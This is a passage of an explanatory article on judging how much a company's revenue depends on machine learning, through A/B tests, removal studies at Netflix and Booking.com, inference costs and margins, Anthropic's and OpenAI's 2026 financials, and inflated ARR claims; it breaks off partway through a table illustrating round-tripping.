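Here p is the conversion rate with the baseline and δ is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For the shop, n ≈ 16 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.001², or about 314,000 users per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many users.

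Even a trial of that size gives an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range of uncertainty, would run from about 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, so the dependence could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. A company with 5,000 prospective customers could reliably detect the model's effect only if it raised conversion from 2% to more than 3%. When a small startup says a trial proved that its model raises sales by 5%, the measured increase is probably random variation.

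A model's effect on revenue is harder to measure than its effect on conversion, because a few large orders can swamp the difference. The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied tested AI-written marketing messages on 13.7 million people for a day. The share of people who bought something rose by 3%, which was statistically significant. Sales rose by 1.6%, but the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of 8%.

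### What a trial can miss

Most trials are short, but users may click on a new feature because it is new and lose interest within a month, or they may need a month to discover that it helps. To measure the longer-term effect, a company can use a *holdback*, launching the new version to nearly everyone but keeping a small group on the old one for months. It can also track what happens after a sale. Fang and colleagues tracked product returns for a year and found that they had not risen, which makes it less likely that the AI had led people to make purchases they regretted.

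The two groups can also affect each other. If a better model wins an advertiser more clicks in one group, those clicks may use up the daily budget that would otherwise have been spent on advertisements to the other group. Revenue then rises in one group and falls in the other, although the advertiser has spent no more in total.

Another problem is the use of a proxy, a measure that is easier to collect than revenue and that the company hopes will rise and fall with it. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes a trial at Yandex, the Russian internet company, in which a new model raised clicks on search advertisements by 2.87% and revenue by 2.26%. On Yandex's network of partner websites, it raised clicks by 2.59% but revenue by only 0.43%. Anyone using clicks as a proxy would have overestimated the revenue gain on the partner websites sixfold. The paper argues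 that the gap is desirable, because advertisers got more of the results they wanted after the click. That may help Yandex keep its advertisers, but the trial did not measure whether it does.

### Recent trials that measured money

Advertising platforms can measure revenue directly because they earn money many times a second, and several published results in 2026. *LASER* (2026) reports that a new model raised advertising revenue by 2.08% in a seven-day trial on 10% of traffic at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The platform considers a lasting gain of 0.5% significant. *Interactor* (2026), about a system that writes descriptions for search advertisements, reports a revenue gain of 0.74%. The trial covered more than 60 million displayed advertisements, but the confidence interval ran from 0.13% to 1.40%, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the reported figure.

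In September 2026, the Chinese video app Kuaishou ran a seven-day trial comparing a new recommendation model with its existing system for advertisements from local businesses. *OneLatent* (2026) reports that the new model led to a 5.157% increase in advertiser spending and an estimated 9.6% increase in revenue. The spending figure is safer to quote because Kuaishou observed it directly, while the revenue figure comes from a separate estimating model.

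These trials compared each upgrade with a working system that already used machine learning, or probably did. They measured only what the upgrade added, so a gain of 2% does not mean that machine learning contributes only 2% of revenue. Thirty-five upgrades of 2% each would double revenue if every gain lasted and none overlapped. But gains do overlap and fade, and companies seldom publish their failures, so adding up published gains would give too high a total.

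### Netflix

Few companies will switch off their best model for a large group of customers to see how much money they lose. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues simulated the loss instead in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026). They built a statistical model of how Netflix viewers choose what to watch, then used it to predict what viewers would do if Netflix chose recommendations by cruder methods.

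In this model, a viewer picks one title a day or watches nothing. Every title has a score for that viewer, made up of how well it suits the viewer's tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and an element of chance. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. Leaving out the element of chance, call the score of title j s_j. The probability that the viewer picks title j is then:

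P(j) = e^(s_j) / (1 + the sum of e^(s_k) over all titles k)

The 1 stands for watching nothing. If Netflix had a single title with a score of 0, the viewer would watch it with probability 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A recommendation bonus of 1 would raise that to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The study defines engagement as the probability that a viewer watches anything on a given day.

The difficulty is telling the bonus apart from taste, since Netflix recommends titles that it expects people to like anyway. The researchers relied on the fact that Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to its recommendations in order to learn from the results. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American subscribers in early 2025, then replaced the recommendations:

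| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Titles chosen at random | −16% |

Matrix factorisation describes each viewer and each title with a short list of numbers, learned from past viewing, and recommends titles whose numbers fit the viewer's. Netflix used it about ten years earlier, and it is itself machine learning, so the 4% estimates what a decade of better models added. The 12% is closer to the effect of removing machine learning from the recommendations. Even with random recommendations, engagement stayed at 84% of its current level, partly because viewers could still search for titles and continue series they had started.

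To check their model, the researchers ran an experiment that made certain categories of title more or less prominent for groups of about a million viewers each. The model's predictions of where the viewing would go had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual viewing. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of small changes, but the experiment altered the recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and replacing the whole system would be a much larger change. The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may exaggerate the 4%. They think their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because viewers would come to trust poor recommendations less. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the other had been a paid contractor.

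The drop in engagement also doesn't measure lost revenue, because Netflix subscribers pay a fixed fee. Someone who watches on 12% fewer days pays the same until they cancel. The revenue loss might be much less than 12% in the first month and could grow over several years. The study mentions internal Netflix estimates that would put a money value on the lost engagement, but it doesn't give the loss as a share of revenue.

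A real experiment at Netflix gives more reliable numbers on a narrower question, how much recent improvements to the recommendation system increased viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all of whom worked for Netflix, analysed a 60-day trial in 2025 with 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the first day's recommendation system, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the trial. The improvements raised hours viewed by 0.37%, the number of plays by 0.62% and the number of days on which a subscriber watched something by 0.21%. These effects held steady or grew over the 60 days, so novelty probably doesn't explain them.

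The two Netflix studies don't fully agree. A gain of 0.21% every two months would compound to about 13% over ten years, three times the 4% that the simulation attributes to a decade of progress. Perhaps early 2025 was a productive time for Netflix's engineers, or later improvements partly replace earlier ones, or the 4% is too low. In any case, scaling up the result of a short trial is a poor way to estimate what a company would lose without its models.

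### Better predictions and better business at Booking.com

Companies often offer accuracy scores as evidence that their models matter. The travel site Booking.com had unusually good data on whether such scores lead to sales, because it tested its models in randomised experiments. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes hundreds of these models, including some that guess whether a visitor is travelling with children or could change their dates. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019), by the same researchers, reviews about 150 models.

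According to a summary of the review on Adrian Colyer's blog, also called *150 successful machine learning models*, Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. But among models the company already had, a better prediction score did not predict better business results. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that the researchers compared the gain in prediction score with the change in conversion for 23 models that had gone through rounds of improvement, and found a correlation of −0.1, which is practically none.

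The researchers suggested several reasons. A model may already have captured nearly all the value available, so further accuracy adds nothing. The old and new versions may make the same predictions for most visitors, so few people's experience changes and any gain is hard to detect. Predictions that are too good can unsettle people. A model can also become very good at increasing a proxy, such as clicks, without increasing bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but with so many near-identical choices, fewer visitors booked.

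If a model slows pages down, the delay can also cancel out the model's benefit. When Booking.com deliberately delayed its pages by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. Its researchers therefore recommended adding a third group to some trials, for whom the model doesn't run. By comparing this group with one for whom the model runs but changes nothing on the page, a company can see how much the delay alone reduces conversion.

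Booking.com's experience is several years old and comes from one company, but the problem persists. According to daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, Pinterest, the image-sharing site, built models that had 20–45% lower error on stored data but brought no improvement or did harm in live tests, partly because information the models had used in training was missing when they ran. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that prediction scores correlated with revenue on one advertising platform, more strongly at some stages of choosing an advertisement than at others. An accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that customers would pay less for a less accurate product, unless the company can show that its past scores moved with its revenue.

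### What an outsider can do

An investor or a large customer can ask for the result of a holdback test, along with the baseline, the number of users, the length and the confidence interval. A company with millions of users has probably run one. If it claims that AI drives its sales but can offer only clicks or accuracy scores, either it has never measured the effect on revenue or the result was disappointing. Small companies deserve more leeway, since they may not have enough users for a useful trial.

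Without the company's help, an outsider has to look for occasions when the model disappeared or changed for reasons unrelated to sales.

An outage can come close to a removal test. When a shop's recommendation model fails, a well-designed site falls back on something simple, such as a list of bestsellers. Suppose card-payment data show that the shop's orders fell 6% below normal for that weekday, while orders at similar shops fell 2%. The model accounted for roughly 4% of orders that day. This estimate is too high if some customers waited and bought the next morning. If the whole site went down, the drop in orders doesn't show how much the model contributed. And if the shop rents its model, similar shops may have lost the same model at the same time, so they can't be used for comparison.

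A change of model lasts longer than an outage, so customers have time to react. But companies tend to launch a new model together with an advertising campaign or a new price, and an outsider can't separate the effects. A change the company didn't choose, such as a supplier withdrawing an old model on a fixed date, is better evidence. If customers neither complain nor cancel after a switch to a clearly weaker model, they probably weren't paying for the quality of the old one. They may still need some model, since the switch doesn't show what they would do without one.

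When a company sells its product both with and without the model, prices can give a range for how much of its revenue depends on the model. Suppose Ledgerleaf charges $40 a month for a basic plan, in which customers type in their own invoices, and $60 for a plan in which the model reads them. Of its 1,000 customers, 700 choose the basic plan and 300 the more expensive one, so monthly revenue is $46,000. If Ledgerleaf withdrew the model, it would lose 13% of its revenue if all 300 moved to the basic plan ($20 each) and 39% if they all left ($60 each).

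A price rise can narrow that range. Suppose Ledgerleaf raises the price of its more expensive plan by $10, to $70, and three-quarters of the customers who drop it move to the basic plan while a quarter leave altogether. If all 300 customers on that plan would split the same way after losing the model, Ledgerleaf would lose $9,000 a month, or about 20% of its revenue. The loss could well be higher, because the customers who drop the plan over $10 probably cared least about the model.

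## What costs and margins reveal

A company's accounts are another way to check its AI claims, because a large model costs money every time somebody uses it. Ordinary software is expensive to write but cheap to run. Once Ledgerleaf's programmers have written a rule that looks for the word "Total", applying it to one more invoice takes a few thousand simple calculations, which cost almost nothing.

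A large language model does far more arithmetic than most software. For each token it reads or writes, it performs roughly two calculations for every weight (a number learned in training) it uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion calculations per token, or 100 trillion to write a 500-token answer. Doing that quickly takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A company that rents its model pays for these through its supplier's bill, while one that runs its own model pays for the machines. Either way, the cost rises with use and normally lowers gross margin.

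### Two companies with the same revenue

Take two invented companies that sell software for reviewing contracts. Both advertise it as AI, and each has $100 of revenue.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Inference | $30 | $1 |
| Other delivery costs (support, hosting, payment fees) | $15 | $16 |
| Gross profit | $55 | $83 |
| Gross margin | 55% | 83% |

Company A probably runs a large model on most of its customers' contracts. Rules wouldn't cost $30 to run, and A has no obvious reason to buy computing it doesn't use. Company B could be using rules, a small model, or a large model that its customers rarely use.

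If B rents its model, an insider can also compare the inference bill with the workload, as with Ledgerleaf's invoices. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, if a typical contract is 20,000 tokens long, $1 pays for reading only 25 contracts, and the model's output costs extra.

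Gross margin alone is much weaker evidence than the inference bill. Suppose a third company spends $1 on inference and $44 on other delivery costs, mostly wages for paralegals who review the contracts by hand. Its gross margin is 55%, the same as A's.

### Where the sign fails

Some models are so small that their cost is barely noticeable in a company's accounts. A fraud-detection model with a million weights needs about two million calculations to score a card payment, a hundred-thousandth of what the large model above needs for a single token. A company that charges shops five cents per payment for those scores would spend almost nothing on inference, even though nearly all its revenue would depend on the model. Many models that rank products or advertisements are also cheap to run relative to the revenue they bring in.

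Even a large model can cost very little if customers use it lightly. Suppose Ledgerleaf rents Sonnet 5.5 to read every invoice, and each invoice takes 1,800 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which cost about half a cent. A customer on the $60 monthly plan who sends 50 invoices a month costs Ledgerleaf 28 cents in inference, or less than 0.5% of what she pays. A programmer might pay another company the same $60 for a coding assistant that reads 10 million tokens and writes 500,000 each month. At the same token prices, that usage costs the seller $25, or 42% of what the programmer pays. Ledgerleaf's accounts would look like company B's, even though a large model does the central task in Ledgerleaf's product.

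So a high inference cost is decent evidence that a company uses a large model, but a low cost does little to rule one out. A high cost also doesn't show that customers pay because of the model. Company A might be spending $30 on a model its customers would hardly miss, and only a removal test could show whether it is.

Accounting choices can change gross margin too. Suppose company A spends $12 on inference for paying customers and $18 on inference for people on a free plan. If A treats the free plan as a way to attract customers, it may book the $18 as marketing, which raises its gross margin from 55% to 73%. Its operating profit stays the same, because that is what remains after subtracting marketing, research and other running costs as well.

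A company that trains its own model usually books the training cost as research, which doesn't lower gross margin. A company that rents a model helps pay for its supplier's training through the price of each token, a direct cost that does lower gross margin. Two companies doing identical work with equally good models can therefore report quite different gross margins.

Price changes also affect margins, even when the product stays the same. If A's supplier halved its prices, A's gross margin would rise from 55% to 70%. If A instead cut its own prices by a fifth and sold the same amount, its margin would fall to 44%. A company can also switch to a cheaper model. Sacra reports that the code editor Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It also reports that such models give coding companies more control over inference costs. An investor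 who sees a margin improve should therefore ask separately for the number of tokens per customer, the price per token and the cost of serving free users.

### Two early criticisms of AI as a business

In 2020 Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *The New Business of AI* that AI companies have worse economics than software companies. The AI companies they had seen often had gross margins of 50–60%, while 60–80% or more was normal for comparable software. They blamed the cost of cloud computing, which often took more than a quarter of revenue, and of people to label data and handle cases the model couldn't. Customers kept producing unusual cases, so these costs didn't fall away with growth as a software company's costs tend to.

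In a follow-up later that year, Casado and Bornstein themselves argued that companies could improve their margins by choosing narrower problems, where unusual cases are rarer. A company with a lower gross margin can also earn more gross profit than one with a higher margin if it sells enough. If company A sold twice as much as company B, it would have $110 of gross profit to B's $83. Since that follow-up, general-purpose models have made much of the labelling unnecessary, because a startup can rent a model that already handles most unusual cases. But customers now give models much longer tasks, which use more computing.

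A 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ suggests that margins are still low. Executives at companies with AI products reported gross margins of about 45% for 2025 and projected a little over 50% for 2026. Each company could decide for itself what to count as a direct cost. ICONIQ also has a financial stake in AI, since it led one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2025. Still, executives have more reason to exaggerate their margins than to understate them, so the survey mostly supports Casado and Bornstein's claims about margins.

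Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their cloud bills, argued more broadly in 2021 that machine learning lacked a business model, and that the companies profiting from it were mainly those selling the computing. But Google's advertising business already depended on machine learning, so the technology was earning a great deal of money in products sold under other names. Quinn's argument was stronger against companies that sold machine learning itself.

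Anthropic has since built a large business that way, despite the claim that nobody could. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. Quinn's point about who gets the money has proved more accurate. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue that year as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Customers' willingness to pay for a model therefore doesn't guarantee its seller a profit.

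### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. The filing is Anthropic's own account of itself, and nobody has audited the figures for the first nine months of 2026. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy. But American law lets investors sue over false statements in such a filing, so it deserves more trust than a press release or a pitch to investors.

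The quarterly figures below come from press and research-firm accounts of the filing, mainly Sacra's profile and Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. "Compute" here means computing and infrastructure. Subtracting the later quarters from the totals gives the first quarter's compute cost and operating result.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
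|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.7bn |
| April–June | $11.6bn | about $5.6bn | 48% | +$1.0bn |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Revenue per dollar of compute had risen to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

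These shares are much higher than company A's 30%, but the two measures aren't comparable because Anthropic's compute cost includes training and research as well as serving customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. That is 15% of revenue, so if Anthropic had no other direct costs, its gross margin would be about 85%, slightly higher than company B's. An analyst relying on gross margin would then mistake Anthropic for an ordinary software company, even though it sells almost nothing except a large model's output.

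The $2.4 billion figure may be unreliable, however, because Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research in the same six months, while Sacra's figures imply only about $8.9 billion for all compute. At least one of these numbers must cover something different from its label.

Two items explain most of Anthropic's third-quarter loss. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted operating margin that Anthropic publishes, which excludes those charges and employees' pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*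 (Nolan, 2026).

The short-term contracts show how much a supplier's terms can matter. If, for illustration, compute under them cost 50% more than under a long-term deal, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion on long-term terms instead of $5.0 billion. Anthropic would then have earned $2.07 per dollar of compute, almost exactly the second-quarter figure, with no difference that customers would notice.

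Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Anthropic had sold the same amount at the old prices, compute would have been 56% of revenue instead of 58%.

Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its business. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over. Under accounting rules, the company records that increase as a loss, although it pays out no money.

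### Customers who can leave and suppliers who must be paid

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came from usage charges and the rest from subscriptions. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the total, and none supplied more than 10%. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together supplied 74% of that year's revenue. Anthropic also estimated that 5–7% of its nine-month revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, so enforcing them would reduce its sales.

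Kahn reports that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion in remaining contracted revenue, less than it earned in the third quarter.

Anthropic's own obligations to suppliers are far larger and harder to escape. Journalists and analysts have published very different totals for them because they count different things:

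| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441bn | The 70% of seven infrastructure agreements that Anthropic can't cancel | Tully |
| At least $475bn | Future purchases of cloud computing from its main partners | Kahn |
| $630bn | The full value of the seven agreements | Tully |
| Up to $750bn | Cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips | Kahn |
| About $800bn | A rough total for all compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
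| $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term deals, leases that have not started and contracts signed after September | Amended filing |

The last figure is the newest and broadest, but Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. According to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note from the investment firm AdValorem, about $214 billion of it is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The payments also stretch to 2045, with $447.5 billion expected by Anthropic to fall due before 2031. Tully's similar figure of $441 billion measures something different, the total that Anthropic can't cancel, regardless of when it falls due.

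Anthropic has about $70 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, it would bring in $68 billion over four quarters, which must also cover salaries and other bills. But it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million new shares in November, worth about $79 billion before fees.

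### Two readings of the same accounts

On a favourable reading, Anthropic has already shown it can earn more than its models cost. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, and Tully was surprised that it had spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Anthropic also expects to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, which would raise its margins even if prices and customers stayed the same.

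Sceptics reply that the good results cover only a short period. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in seven. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in that quarter to 47% in the next. The low spending on equipment may not last either, because Anthropic has begun to equip some data centres itself instead of renting everything. Williams, who is favourable overall, writes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments, and that demand for Claude may be nearing saturation.

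The third-quarter loss does little to support the sceptics, since the donation charges account for all of it. The mismatch between the contracts is a better argument. If customers used 30% less next year, Anthropic's revenue would drop almost immediately, while much of its compute bill would stay the same. How serious that is depends on future growth, which the accounts don't show. A PitchBook analyst quoted by MarketWatch estimated that his valuation of Anthropic could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up. Its disclosed commitments for that period are below $600 billion.

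None of this casts doubt on the claim that Anthropic's revenue depends on machine learning. Optimists and sceptics both assume that customers are paying for the model. They disagree about whether enough customers will keep paying to cover its costs.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so it publishes much less. It told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

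That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that also draws on the *Journal*. Excluding that pay, OpenAI's operating margin was −109%, an improvement on −150% in the second quarter. Anthropic's 15% margin also excludes share-based pay, so the two are roughly comparable.

Both companies mainly sell access to large models, yet their operating margins differ by 124 percentage points, so operating margin is a poor measure of dependence on machine learning. Part of the gap may come from the cost of serving ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing, and part from research on future models. OpenAI's published figures don't separate those costs from the cost of serving paying customers, so outsiders can't tell whether it loses money on paying customers.

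## Whether the reported revenue is real and likely to last

Removal tests and gross margins both start from a revenue figure, and the figure a startup announces is often not one that an auditor would call revenue. Suppose Ledgerleaf wins a chain of garages as a customer, at $10,000 a month. By 31 December it could attach several different numbers to that one customer:

| Figure | What has happened | Amount |
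|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | In January the garages wrote that they expected to buy a year's service | $120,000 |
| Pilot | In February and March they tried the product at a reduced price | $6,000 |
| Booking | In April they signed a one-year contract, to start in June | $120,000 |
| Annualised revenue | In June the service began, at $10,000 a month | $120,000 |
| Recognised revenue | By the end of December Ledgerleaf had provided seven months of service under the contract | $70,000 |
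| Cash received | The garages had paid for four of those months | $40,000 |
| Renewal | The garages will decide next summer | Unknown |

The evidence generally gets stronger down the table. A letter of intent rarely obliges the customer to buy, and a pilot shows only that a customer is curious enough to try the product. A booking is a signed contract, but it may let the customer cancel after a few months without giving a reason.

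Accounting rules govern recognised revenue. An accounting professor explains in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025) that a company books revenue when it has provided the service or delivered the goods. Cash received is stronger evidence than recognised revenue, since customers sometimes don't pay their invoices. A renewal is the best sign that revenue will last, because the customer has used the product for a year and is paying for it again.

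Some founders count short pilots as annual recurring revenue. An investor told Garfinkle about a defence startup that claimed $325,000 in annual recurring revenue. When the investor asked how the contract had come about, the founder said it was a two-week pilot and that he had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying.

### Annualised revenue in practice

Startups usually announce annualised revenue as ARR, which can mean two things. The older meaning, annual recurring revenue, counts only what customers under contract pay regularly. The other, annualised run-rate revenue, scales up all recent sales to a full year, whether or not they are likely to recur. TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) notes that founders may scale up a month, a week or even a single day of sales.

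Suppose a startup takes in $1 million in March, multiplies it by 12, and announces annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $12 million. If 40% of the March revenue came from companies running three-month pilots, only the other $600,000 recurs, which makes $7.2 million a year. If a quarter of the pilot revenue turns into ordinary contracts at the same price, ARR rises to $8.4 million. Without new customers, the startup will reach $12 million only if every pilot converts.

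A company can also announce *contracted ARR*, which adds signed contracts that have not started yet. A company that sells to hospitals may need nine months to install its product, so its signed contracts can help investors estimate next year's revenue. But the company is supposed to subtract the customers it expects to lose before they start paying, and it shouldn't call the result ARR. In the early years of subscription software, 80–90% of contracted revenue typically became ARR, according to Garfinkle, so the contracted figure was roughly 11–25% higher than ARR. One investor told TechCrunch that he had seen AI-era companies whose contracted ARR was 70% higher than their ARR, and that much of the difference would never become revenue.

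Discounts early in a contract can widen the gap between reported annual recurring revenue (ARR) and what customers currently pay. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $20,000 in each of the first two years and $200,000 in the third. The average is $80,000 a year, four times what the customer pays now, and the customer may well leave before the third year. A former employee of another startup told TechCrunch that the company had counted a year-long free pilot as ARR, with its board's knowledge, although the customer could cancel before paying the full amount.

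The Information has also reported practices such as including one-off consulting fees in reported revenue, or showing investors rapid growth without explaining that much of it comes from one or two large customers. In October 2026, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) described founders and investors still questioning whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that have yet to produce sales.

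Investors sometimes know the true figure when a company publicly overstates its ARR. One startup's marketing materials gave its ARR as $50 million when it was actually $42 million, but an employee told TechCrunch that investors could see the lower number in the company's books. The people misled there were customers, job applicants and readers of the news.

### How quickly revenue can disappear

Even an accurate annualised figure assumes that customers stay. *Retention* is the share of customers or revenue that remains after a set time. A company that loses 5% of its remaining revenue every month has 0.95¹², or about 54%, of its original revenue after a year.

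If a company started with $1 million of monthly revenue, lost 5% of its revenue each month and found no new customers, it would take in about $8.7 million over the next twelve months, although its run rate was $12 million. To keep its revenue level, it would have to replace $50,000 of monthly revenue every month. If it lost 2% a month instead, it would have 78% of its monthly revenue after a year without new customers.

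Retention figures also depend on what the company counts. If three of ten equally paying customers leave and the other seven each spend 50% more, the company has kept 70% of its customers and 105% of its revenue. Both figures are useful, but a company that publishes only the second may be relying on a shrinking group of customers.

Fast growth can also hide customer losses. Suppose a startup signed 100 customers a year ago, and half have since left. This month it signed 900 more, who are all under contract. It can say that it has kept 95% of the customers it has ever signed, although half of those who had a chance to leave did so. An investor can avoid this by asking for a separate retention rate for each month's new customers.

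### Disputes over announced figures

In the summer of 2025, Cluely's chief executive, Roy Lee, told a reporter that the startup's ARR had doubled in a week to $7 million. Bort's *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits to Publicly Lying about Revenue Numbers* reports that he admitted in March 2026 that this was a lie. Telecomlive's *Silicon Valley’s hottest AI metric is also its least trusted* gives his corrected figure as $5.2 million, so he had overstated ARR by about a third.

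The dispute over 11x, which sells an AI agent that finds potential customers and writes to them, was about both its revenue and its customer list. TechCrunch's March 2025 article *a16z- and Benchmark-backed 11x has been claiming customers it doesn’t have* drew on nearly two dozen sources, including investors and employees. The data company ZoomInfo said 11x had been naming it as a customer since November, two months before ZoomInfo began a one-month trial. ZoomInfo did not buy the product, which it said had performed significantly worse than its own sales staff. Airtable, which 11x's website also listed, had only run a short trial. 11x did have other, real customers, and two of them confirmed to TechCrunch that they used its products.

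According to employees, 11x had customers sign one-year contracts that they could leave after three months, then counted the full year as annual recurring revenue (ARR), even after some customers had left. One employee said the company might report $14 million when contracts that had passed the three-month point were worth only about $3 million. An employee also said that 70–80% of customers left. The two claims are consistent, since losing 70–80% of $14 million would leave between $2.8 million and $4.2 million.

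11x replied that it reported contracted ARR to its board, that its investors knew this, and that its retention was by then 79%. It blamed human error for the few customer names it had been slow to remove. Benchmark, an investor, said 11x had been open with it about the break clauses. TechCrunch doesn't say how 11x calculated the 79%, which could be accurate if the product had improved or if 11x was measuring different customers. Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025) reports that the founder, Hasan Sukkar, stepped down as chief executive that May, saying that different phases of growth need different leadership.

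OnlyCFO defended 11x in *AI Company Accused of Fraud* by pointing out that accounting rules don't define ARR. But a founder who lies to investors about ARR can face criminal charges. American prosecutors charged the founder of the AI startup SKAEL with misleading investors about its ARR and revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*.

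Companies can also disagree about how to count revenue even when nobody doubts that the customers paid. Fortune (2026) reported in April on an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic overstated its annualised revenue by about $8 billion. She objected to how Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 expense, while OpenAI would record only $70 of revenue for certain sales, though the profit is the same either way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model could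 reach different conclusions.

Dresser's $8 billion was about a quarter of the run rate Anthropic had announced that month. But a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that OpenAI's method would lower the figure by only 6–10%. Even a cut of a quarter would leave Anthropic ahead, because its annualised revenue would fall from $65 billion to about $49 billion, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion. Investors do react to these figures. In October, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

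### Round-tripping

*Round-tripping* means sending money to a supposed customer who sends it back as payment, so that it looks like revenue. Suppose Ledgerleaf has $1 million from investors and a friendly company, Partner Ltd, that keeps 2% of each payment for its trouble:

| Step | Revenue reported so far | Cash in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ledgerleaf starts with investors' money | $0 | $1,000,000 |
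| It pays Partner for "consulting" | $0 | $0 |
| Partner pays back 98% for "subscriptions" | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| Ledgerleaf sends that money out again | $980,000 | $0 |
| Partner pays back 98% of it | $1,940,400 | $960,400 |

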